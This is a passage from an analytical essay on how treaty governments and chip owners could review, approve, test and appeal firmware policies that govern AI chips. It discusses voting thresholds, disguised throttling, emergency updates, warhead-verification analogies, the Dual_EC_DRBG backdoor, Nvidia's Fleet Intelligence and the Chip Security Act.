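| 7. Rebuild the binary | A separate build team | Hash, tools and settings |
| 8. Sign, object or abstain | The official who controls the key | A signed statement that names the hash |
| 9. Confirm that the registry entry matches | The registry office | The entry and its inclusion proof |

If the drafter changes anything in response to a question, the archive gets a new hash, and the results of steps 3 to 7 no longer automatically apply. Reviewers can keep their findings on files whose own hashes are unchanged, but somebody has to check which files those are. Otherwise an approver could sign changes they haven't reviewed.

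Reviewers should ask the questions in step 4 in writing. A well-hidden weakness looks like an honest bug, as the contest on warhead-verification code showed, so reviewers will seldom be able to prove that a drafter planted one on purpose. But a drafter who has to explain each odd line must either give the real reason or put a false one on record.

Interviews could also help parties review a policy. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower programmes as checks on AI companies, and say these can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design. Fewer people need to know about a change to a few lines of firmware, so interviews are probably less useful for checking policies than for checking chips.

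An objection in step 8 has the same effect on the chip as an abstention, but other governments can distinguish the two. An objection should therefore identify the failed check and include the counterexample, so that anyone can run it. An approver might abstain because it has found no fault but hasn't finished its review, or because it will tolerate the policy without endorsing it. If every approver has to sign, that abstention blocks the update. The UN Security Council avoids this problem by not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. A treaty could create a signed abstention with the same effect, but the firmware would need extra logic to accept it.

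### What a refusal is worth

A party's vote determines what it can do with its findings. The middle column below covers a case with five approvers, any three of whom can authorise a policy.

| | Approver with a veto | One vote in a 3-of-5 system | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of refusing | Stops the policy | Stops it if two others also refuse | None on the count |
| Best use of a bad finding | Demand an amendment | Convince two other approvers | Publish it and find an approver to take it up |
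| Main danger | Deadlock, or another approver's veto | A majority that agrees on a harmful rule | Hearing about the draft too late |

If a policy needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ approvers, $n-k+1$ refusals block it. Aarne and Petrie put the number at $n-k$, which is one too few, because two refusals in the 3-of-5 system still leave three signatures. If states have different numbers of votes, totalling $W$, and an update needs $K$ of them, a state with more than $W-K$ votes can block it alone. With 20 votes in total and a threshold of 14, a state needs seven votes to do this.

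A party without a vote depends on evidence that others can check for themselves, such as a solver's counterexample. It also needs to receive the draft on the same day as the approvers. Small states that share one signature could lose most of their review time if their representative takes a week to pass the draft on.

Vetoes can also make the rules too weak. Any new restriction needs every approver's consent, so the approver least worried about risk limits how cautious everyone can be. Aarne and Petrie also consider an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could gain by refusing to sign anything, because everyone else's chips would lock down when the current policy expires. If the others can extend the policy without it, they avoid the lockdown, but the approver can still gain by vetoing any repair to the restrictions and remaining the only state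 not bound by them. Requiring fewer approvals for repairs would help, but a majority could then pass an unwelcome rule by calling it a repair.

Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for majority voting, because it could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept it if none of them knew which of them it would restrain.

### A rule aimed at one state's chips

Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority of parties could throttle chips used mainly by one state, and this case is a good test of the review. The majority might do so because of a political dispute or to make a leading AI developer share its technology.

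Suppose four of five approvers want to slow down state E. A rule naming E's chips would be too obvious, so their draft says: "Chips that cannot report 8-bit operations separately must run at half speed." The covering note explains that these chips are harder to monitor, which is true. The semantic diff correctly reports that chips without a separate 8-bit counter will slow down, but it doesn't mention E. The inventory does. If such chips provide 80% of E's computing capacity and 5% of everyone else's, the losses are

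$$0.80 \times 0.5 = 40\% \quad\text{for E, and}\quad 0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5\% \quad\text{for the others.}$$

E would find this out in step 6, if its own companies hadn't already complained.

The majority could hide the rule better by moving it out of the policy text. The counting code might overestimate one instruction that only E's chips use, so that their workloads reach the ceiling early. Comparing the two policies would not show this, but tests on the chips could if the test workloads use that instruction. A learned classifier could have the same effect if its designers trained it on few examples from E's chips. If it wrongly stopped 1% of compliant workloads on those chips and 0.1% elsewhere, a test with 10,000 compliant workloads in each group should produce about 100 false alarms on E's chips and 10 on the others, a clear difference. However, E's developers would have to supply realistic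 workloads for the test, and they may consider those secret.

So a competent review would probably reveal the throttling in most of these forms. It wouldn't prove that the majority meant to harm E, since the stated reason may be sincere. It also wouldn't stop the policy, because four approvers are willing to sign and only three signatures are needed. E would have to persuade two of them not to sign. Colluding states may not even try to hide what they are doing. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

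The treaty could make part of the problem measurable by, for example, requiring the signature of any state whose estimated loss from a policy is more than three times the average. States would then argue over the chip inventory, and one that wanted a veto could deliberately buy the affected chips, but a number is still easier to argue about than the fairness of a rule.

### Monthly policies and ten-minute updates

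Aarne and Petrie expect one-month lifetimes at first, and Dalrymple wants ten-minute updates for emergencies. Both figures are for how quickly chips can take a new policy, and people may need much longer to judge one.

Thorough review of software has historically taken years. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that programmers can eliminate exploitable bugs. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a possible component, needed roughly 20 person-years for their original proof about fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Finishing it in a month would have taken 240 people, even if they had lost no time to coordination. Dalrymple expects AI to make such proofs take much less work, and the compression library that an AI system rewrote in Lean is some evidence for this, but people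 will still have to decide what to prove.

A month is enough time to review a modest change. If owners need seven days to install the policy and the parties reserve five for an amendment and a second build, 18 of the 30 days remain for review. A change to the counting code may well need longer. Repeatedly extending the current policy would give the parties time to review such a change properly, while a short lifetime would still limit how long an owner can refuse an update. The rules on extensions therefore matter at least as much as the lifetime.

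People cannot review new content in ten minutes. The solver would finish in time, since it compared Cedar policies in a fraction of a second, but nobody could read unfamiliar code or ask the drafter a question. Updates this fast are safe only if the parties have already reviewed their content.

Petrie and Aarne suggest letting a smaller majority change parameters within a fixed range. The parties could then review the whole range slowly, and a few approvers could pick a value from it in an emergency. Each party should assume that its rivals will pick the worst value. Suppose the ceiling on training runs can move between $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$ operations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, passes $10^{25}$ in less than twelve days. A small group could therefore halt almost every large training run in the world within minutes by choosing the lowest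 value. That might be necessary if an AI system is out of control, but the group could also do it to interrupt a competitor.

The parties could limit the damage by making emergency values lapse after 72 hours unless the full quorum confirms them, and by allowing at most two per quarter. An owner could then lose at most 144 of the roughly 2,190 hours in a quarter to false alarms, or 6.6%. Emergency changes should only tighten the policy, because a loosening can wait. They also should not change the list of signers, because a group that could do that in ten minutes could take over the system before anyone else had read the update. Dalrymple wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum, which is reasonable for a system that may start with one country and grow, but such a change should not go through the emergency process.

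In some emergencies, changing a policy's parameters won be enough. For example, moving the ceiling wouldn't stop a danger that came from thousands of small workloads, each far below $10^{25}$. The parties could prepare several complete emergency policies, review them in advance and record their hashes. To review a policy during an emergency, each approver would then only have to check its hash against the recorded ones. Each approver would also need someone awake with access to the signing key, and a key that an official can use within ten minutes at night is easier to steal than one in a vault.

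One clear benefit of fast updates is that they leave a state little to gain from delaying a stricter policy. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could put off installing such a policy until its rivals are already bound by it. The resulting advantage could last for weeks with a one-month lifetime, but it almost disappears with ten-minute updates.

### The warhead inspector's problem

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival governments trying to trust the same piece of electronics. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier processes the measurements internally and shows only "pass" or "fail". In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) use "certification" for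 assuring the host that the barrier leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for assuring the inspector that the result is true. The two conflict because the more control the host has over the device, the less the inspector can trust its result. Glaser told Princeton Engineering for *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

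An approver's own companies and its rivals will both run the chip policy under review. The approver therefore wants to know that its companies' chips won't send anything out and that its rivals' chips will count accurately.

Britain and Norway started developing an information barrier in 2007. According to the UK government, they began with cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely without sharing weapon secrets. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), the project's first report, describes a joint design that each country built separately. A detector feeds an electronic unit, which shows a green or a red light and then deletes the data. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module and can take the removed one apart. After the measurement, the inspector can still examine everything except the module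 that processed the data.

Both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear state and Britain inspected it. But nobody did the hardest part of the inspection routine, which was to authenticate the equipment that the host had supplied for the secure area.

A later version measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and then changed it to improve its accuracy. They also wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code to learn which was easier to authenticate. Assembly is harder to read, but it corresponds closely to the instructions that the processor executes, so an inspector has less need to trust a compiler. Two friendly countries had worked for eight years on the device, a box with two lights, but the Initiative still called it a research tool in its 2015 report,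 also titled *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*. It described authenticating equipment and guarding it afterwards as "elaborate and time-consuming".

In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the host's ambiguous descriptions left the Norwegian inspectors unsure what a storage building was for. Treaty parties could misunderstand terms like "cluster" or "training run" just as easily.

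### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier, and blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Their alternative uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so it may be the best understood processor in the world.

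The machine's age matters as much as its simplicity. A designer in the 1970s could hardly have hidden a switch to defeat an inspection device that nobody had thought of yet. The machine's slowness also limits how elaborate any tricks in its software can be.

The device compares a warhead with a template recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It collects 262,144 radiation events, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. If $M_i$ is the number in group $i$ and $T_i$ the number in the template, it calculates

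$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

and accepts the warhead if the result is small enough. The two governments would negotiate the limit beforehand. In tests with weak laboratory sources, the Apple recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern commercial detector, and the method could pick up subtle differences between sources. The processor still needs two custom-made cards to run the detector and digitise its signals, and these don't have the advantage of age. Kütt and Glaser published their designs for that reason. An inspector would also want to make sure that nobody had put a modern chip inside an old casing.

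A guarantee processor that has to encrypt a chip's traffic can't be as simple as a 6502. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, encrypting 900 gigabytes a second at about 75 operations per byte takes nearly $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, and a 6502 performs fewer than a million. An old or very basic processor could compare a tally with a ceiling once an hour, but it would have to rely on a faster processor for an accurate tally.

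The argument from age does not apply to the policy itself, because the parties write every policy after the treaty, knowing exactly what it will control. They may also replace a policy after a month, whereas an information barrier does one job that never changes, so a government could spend years examining it. The barrier runs for a few minutes while both sides watch, but millions of governed chips would run continuously in buildings owned by the people they restrict. A faulty policy can also shut down a data centre, while a faulty barrier gives a wrong answer.

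Chip policies are easier to examine than a rival's warheads in one respect, because each government can copy a policy and run it on its own machines with as many invented workloads as it likes.

### Suspicion of the standard itself

Every check depends on the parties trusting the underlying standards, including the signature scheme and the processor design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency (NSA) planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

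Dual_EC_DRBG produces random numbers, which encryption software needs for its secret keys. The American standards agency NIST published it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, where points can be multiplied by whole numbers but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. Let $x(\cdot)$ be a point's first coordinate. From a secret number $s$, the generator computes

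$$\text{output: most of } x(sQ), \qquad \text{next secret: } s' = x(sP).$$

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. From one output, that person can recover $sQ$ after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, and then compute

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

This gives the next secret and therefore every later "random" number. Two researchers at Microsoft, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007. The standard was public and anyone could check their mathematics, but studying it could not show whether somebody had $d$. NIST withdrew the generator only after NSA documents leaked in 2013 increased the suspicion.

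The DES encryption standard, from the 1970s, contained tables of numbers that its designers didn't explain, and many people suspected a deliberate weakness. Outside experts took about fifteen years to learn that the tables were a protection. Around 1990, academic researchers published a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. DES's short key, however, was a real weakness.

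A reviewer should therefore ask where every unexplained constant in a policy came from. If a constant only has to be random, the parties can generate it together. Each party picks a secret number and shares its hash, as with the build results, and the parties reveal and combine the numbers only after all the hashes are shared. This prevents any party from choosing the constant to fit a secret like $d$.

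### Joint designs and paired processors

Aarne and Petrie recommend the same practice for the hardware, with engineers from rival states designing it together and justifying each choice to one another. A choice with a hidden purpose should then stand out because its supporters can't explain why it beats the alternatives. The UK-Norway Initiative also came to favour joint design, starting from a detailed agreed specification. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that outsiders could trust it if they can inspect random samples of the finished hardware. The tamper-protected enclosure may need joint design even more, since engineers can prove little mathematically about physical defences.

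Publishing a design helps only if people study it, and some evidence suggests they would. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems. These systems are easier to examine, and their developers are more willing to fix what the testers find.

Two rival blocs that can't work together could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every decision passes through both processors, and the device locks down if they disagree. A backdoor in one processor is useless unless the other has it too. Countries outside both blocs can trust the device as long as they believe that the blocs won't collude. Aarne and Petrie think the added cost might be acceptable if the overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The part that compares the processors' outputs still needs protection that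 both blocs trust, perhaps from two enclosures, one inside the other.

The weakness of this design is that either bloc can stop a chip by making its own processor disagree. Accidental errors would also stop chips. If each processor gets one decision in a billion wrong, a million chips that check once an hour would make 24 million decisions a day, and about one chip would lock down every three weeks, which is tolerable. A difference in how the blocs interpret the policy would be far worse, because it could lock every chip at the same moment. Cedar's developers found ten disagreements between two versions of their own language, so the blocs would need an exact definition of theirs and extensive testing before they connected the processors.

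Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want to make them hard to break. They advise against this for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could leave a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it later to restrict its rival's chips. Using two processors exposes that kind of sabotage, but it can't protect against a bad policy, because both would carry it out correctly.

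## What a chip owner can check and refuse

A chip owner usually has no vote on a new policy and can refuse one only until the current policy expires. Suppose a faulty policy would wrongly block 3% of an owner's work. The owner would lose 3% of its computing capacity by installing the policy, but would lose nearly all of its capacity if it was still refusing when the current policy expired. Most owners would therefore install almost any policy. Refusing makes sense if the policy could do something worse than reduce capacity, such as leak a model's weights, or if so many owners refuse together that the approvers have to withdraw it. Otherwise, checking a policy helps an owner get evidence to an approver in time or reschedule work that the policy will block.

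### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

No chip yet takes its policies from a group of governments, but a dispute over Nvidia's chips has already raised the question of how an owner can trust a chip. In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location-tracking features could serve as backdoors into secure systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denied that they could. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argued that these would give hackers a way in.

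That argument also applies to a guarantee processor that enforces a policy, because the processor is a kill switch even if everyone knows about it. Anyone who stole k signing keys could issue an update that stops every chip that installs it.

Checking a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

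$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}, \qquad c \approx 300{,}000 \text{ km per second}.$$

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer as long as the identity key stays inside the chip. The test doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for its GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Customers would install the software themselves, and it could not change a chip's settings. The company repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. But according to Infobae, it confirmed to Reuters that the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official described a way to estimate the location from communication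 delays.

The service later stopped being optional for some companies. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start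 date and did not explain how audits would check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for providers that don't comply.

A neocloud that read all of the published software in May could have correctly concluded that it was harmless and optional, but could not have learned from the code that Nvidia would make it compulsory in November. Similarly, owners of governed chips could not learn from reading a policy how governments will later use any data it collects, because governments can find new uses for the data without changing the policy.

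### Which parts an owner can inspect

The part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on the owner's servers, called the agent, is open source. In the agent's README, Nvidia (2026) links to instructions for building it from source and describes an offline mode that writes the collected data to local files. An owner can therefore compile the agent, run it offline, and read what it would have sent. Nvidia's *Releases* page gives checksums for the ready-made versions. An owner can use these to confirm that a download arrived intact, but not that Nvidia compiled it from the published code.

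The rest of the system is harder to examine.

| Part | Who can read the code | What an owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the server | Anyone | The source, its own build, and the data in the local files |
| DCGM, the software that reads the GPU's sensors | Anyone for some parts, apparently only Nvidia for others | The open parts and the output |
| Firmware on the GPU | Nvidia | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values |
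| Cloud and attestation services | Nvidia | Dashboards, reports, and a pass or fail |

The entry for DCGM is uncertain because Nvidia's documents seem inconsistent. In its May 2026 introduction to the service, Nvidia calls DCGM open source, but the agent's installation notes require a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. Owners who compile the agent therefore probably still run some code they can't read.

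For attestation, the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that Nvidia has certified. Nvidia's service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is running firmware Nvidia built, but the chip would still pass if Nvidia had put a backdoor in that firmware. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can run the agent but can't use this attestation.

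So the published code doesn't settle the Chinese regulator's question, which was mainly about the chip. Owners have to trust Nvidia's account of the firmware, though this isn't evidence of a backdoor. They can check the agent themselves if they review the code of each version. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, but an administrator has to install it with full control of the server, so a later version could do much more.

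### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that in July Beijing denounced a plan to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill with minimal changes. At that point, the leaders had not released the final text, and Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year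 for half a century, had yet to pass this one.

The final wording may differ from the amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's House sponsor, filed in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The amendment lists four kinds:

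- periodic inspections where the customer keeps the chips;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all of them;
- location checks that use signal timing;
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing.

The requirement would cover data-centre chips abroad but not those in the United States, and the Secretary could waive it under certain conditions if it hurt American competitiveness.

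In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version had a 180-day deadline. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

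The amendment does not clearly prohibit kill switches. It says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, but it may still allow the Secretary to require one. It also lets the Secretary require additional mechanisms later and leaves other export-control powers untouched. Lawyers could argue that Congress means to rule out kill switches, but the wording "the Secretary may not require" would have made that clear.

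The Act is meant to find diverted chips and wouldn't give anyone a way to turn them off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence and verify it before connecting. That would bring owners much closer to their position under a pushed policy.

### Seven days to install a policy

Suppose owners have seven days between the approvers' last signature and the old policy's expiry. A careful owner could use them like this.

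| Day | What the owner does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the signatures, the registry entry and its inclusion proof | The file is unlogged or differs from the entry |
| 1–2 | Rebuilds the binary, or gets the hash from named rebuilders | The hashes differ |
| 2–3 | Runs the policy in report-only mode and replays past jobs | It refuses a job that the owner expected it to allow |
| 4 | Installs it on a few machines | They refuse or slow down jobs that passed the replay |
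| 5–6 | Installs it on the rest in stages | The same |
| 7 | Asks every chip for an attestation | A chip reports the wrong hash |

An owner with fifty chips can't employ a build team, but it could choose two rebuilders, perhaps a university in one bloc and a security company in another, and install only what both have reproduced. It should name them publicly, so that their reputations are at stake and other owners notice if one stops publishing results.

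In report-only mode, a policy makes decisions but doesn't act on them. Web browsers already do this for website security rules, which lets a site see what a stricter rule would block before enforcing it. A guarantee processor would need special support to run two policies side by side, because an update normally replaces the old firmware. Without that support, the owner can run the policy on an ordinary computer and feed it the tallies and licences that the chips have recorded. This wouldn't test a change to the counting code, since the recorded tallies come from the old code. To test that, the owner would have to rerun a sample of real jobs on a test machine with the new firmware.

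Installing in stages limits the damage from faults that these tests miss. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though it withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of the software late, but that setting didn't apply to configuration files. Chip owners should therefore install parameter changes in stages, as well as new software versions.

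Rollback protection prevents the first machines that get a new policy from returning to the old one, so an owner should choose machines it can spare, but they should include every type of chip and every site. The group must also be large enough to trigger the policy's rules. The worked policy exempts clusters of up to 512 chips, so a trial on 200 chips would never test the condition that applies to larger clusters.

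For the attestations on day 7, the owner needs the hash itself so that it can compare that hash with the hash of its own rebuild. With only a pass or fail from the manufacturer, the owner would be relying on the manufacturer's reference values.

### What a clean replay shows

Suppose the owner replays 200,000 past jobs and the new policy refuses none of them. If the policy refuses a fraction $p$ of jobs, and the jobs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

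$$(1-p)^{200{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{200{,}000} = 0.0015\%.$$

If future jobs resemble past ones, an owner that starts 2,000 jobs a day can expect at most about one refusal a month.

That may be too optimistic, because many jobs are near-copies. If the 200,000 jobs came from 400 programs that the owner ran 500 times each, the sample could provide little more evidence than 400 independent jobs, which would give a bound of about 0.75%.

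The count also treats a ten-minute test and a three-month training run as equals. If only 40 of the jobs were large training runs, the bound for large runs alone is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%,$$

or about one in fourteen. A developer would hardly find that reassuring if a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. The owner should therefore calculate separate bounds for the kinds of job it can least afford to lose.

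Replay can also show how often the worked policy's new clock rule would apply, which the semantic diff does not, if the owner's records include the state of the clock. If the records leave it out, whoever runs the replay has to fill in a value, and "synchronised" would produce a clean result even if the clock had not been synchronised.

### Rules aimed at new circumstances

Suppose the treaty parties lower the training ceiling to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The owner's largest past run used $4 \times 10^{25}$, so the replay shows no refusals. But the owner's next model needs $8 \times 10^{25}$, so its training will stop five-eighths of the way through.

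A drafter can also write a rule that no past job could trigger. For example, a policy might refuse every job from 1 March onwards that is licensed by an agency one state is about to create. Replaying 200 million past jobs would lower the bound to 0.0000015%, but the policy would still refuse every job licensed by the new agency. The bound applies only to jobs drawn from the same population as the sample, and that population doesn't include these jobs.

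Owners can partly address this by editing the records before the replay. They can move the dates forward a year, let licences lapse, double the number of chips, and add every job they have planned. That would expose the lowered ceiling, and perhaps the rule about the new agency, if someone at the company had heard of it. But edited records, like other tests, would probably miss a trap that depends on a secret number, so a solver is better for policies it can analyse.

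### Notice, reasons and appeal

Owners can do these checks only if the treaty gives them time. The notice period should start when owners receive the source and the binary, since they can't test an announcement. But a long notice period also gives people time to avoid the new policy. If the parties announce a lower ceiling three months ahead, developers may rush to start large runs under the old one. The parties could exempt runs that began before the announcement and apply the new ceiling to all later ones. Emergency updates have to take effect without a notice period, which is another reason for them to expire quickly.

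When a chip refuses a job, the owner needs to know why. The guarantee processor could sign a record of each refusal with the time, the policy's hash, the rule responsible, and the facts it used, such as the tally and the licence number. Cedar already returns the rules that determined each decision, along with any errors. The owner can then run the published policy on the recorded facts. If the policy allows the job, the chip applied it incorrectly. If the policy also refuses the job, the owner can check the facts. Wrong facts mean an error in the counting or the licence data, while correct facts mean the owner's complaint is with the rule itself. The records may reveal a company's plans, so the owner should keep them and share them only when disputing a refusal.

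If a secret classifier blocked the job, giving detailed reasons could help people evade the classifier. The parties could give the reasons only to an independent examiner, but the owner would then have to trust the examiner.

An appeals body needs a way to change what the chip does, because a ruling alone won't restart a job. An ordinary policy update needs k signatures and affects everyone. The parties could instead give the body a key for signing exemptions, each of which would cover one workload on named chips, carry an expiry date and be entered in the public registry. Because this key would be valuable to steal, the chip should limit how much computing the key can authorise. Appeals also need to be fast. If a refusal idles 10,000 chips that rent for \$2 an hour (an invented price), a five-day appeal costs \$2.4 million even if the owner wins.

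Huizenga's amendment offers owners only some of these protections. It requires public consultation before the rules take effect, and the rules must allow reasonable time to verify or repair a tracking mechanism before anyone has to report that it has failed. But the amendment also adopts a section of existing export law that exempts the government's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so an owner would have few ways to challenge a decision in court.

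### A baseline that nobody can take away

Notice and appeal depend on governments keeping their promises. Aarne and Petrie's baseline policy, which always permits some computation, would protect an owner even if governments broke those promises. Updates must not be able to change this policy, because k approvers could otherwise reduce the computation it permits to zero, but that also means nobody can fix the policy if it has a flaw.

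Suppose the baseline lets any group of up to eight chips run whatever the owner likes, with links to chips outside the group switched off. At $10^{15}$ operations a second each, eight chips can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations a year, so they would need around 400 years to reach $10^{26}$. A hospital could keep using a modest diagnostic model during a dispute, but a leading developer would lose most of its business.

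If the firmware had a bug that left the links on, any owner could let its policy expire and train models of any size, and no update could stop it. Even a baseline without bugs could become too permissive if eight chips were one day enough to train a dangerous model.

A very simple baseline reduces the first risk. A rule that only switches off links has no tallies, licences or dates to get wrong, so the parties could examine it for years before the first chip leaves the factory. A simple baseline wouldn't help with the second risk, because in that case the rule would be working as intended.

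The parties could instead allow changes to the baseline under much stricter conditions, such as every approver's signature and a year's notice. A bloc that wanted to shut down its rival's chips would then need the rival's consent, which would probably protect owners in either bloc well enough. Owners in states without a vote would have to rely on at least one approver refusing to sign.
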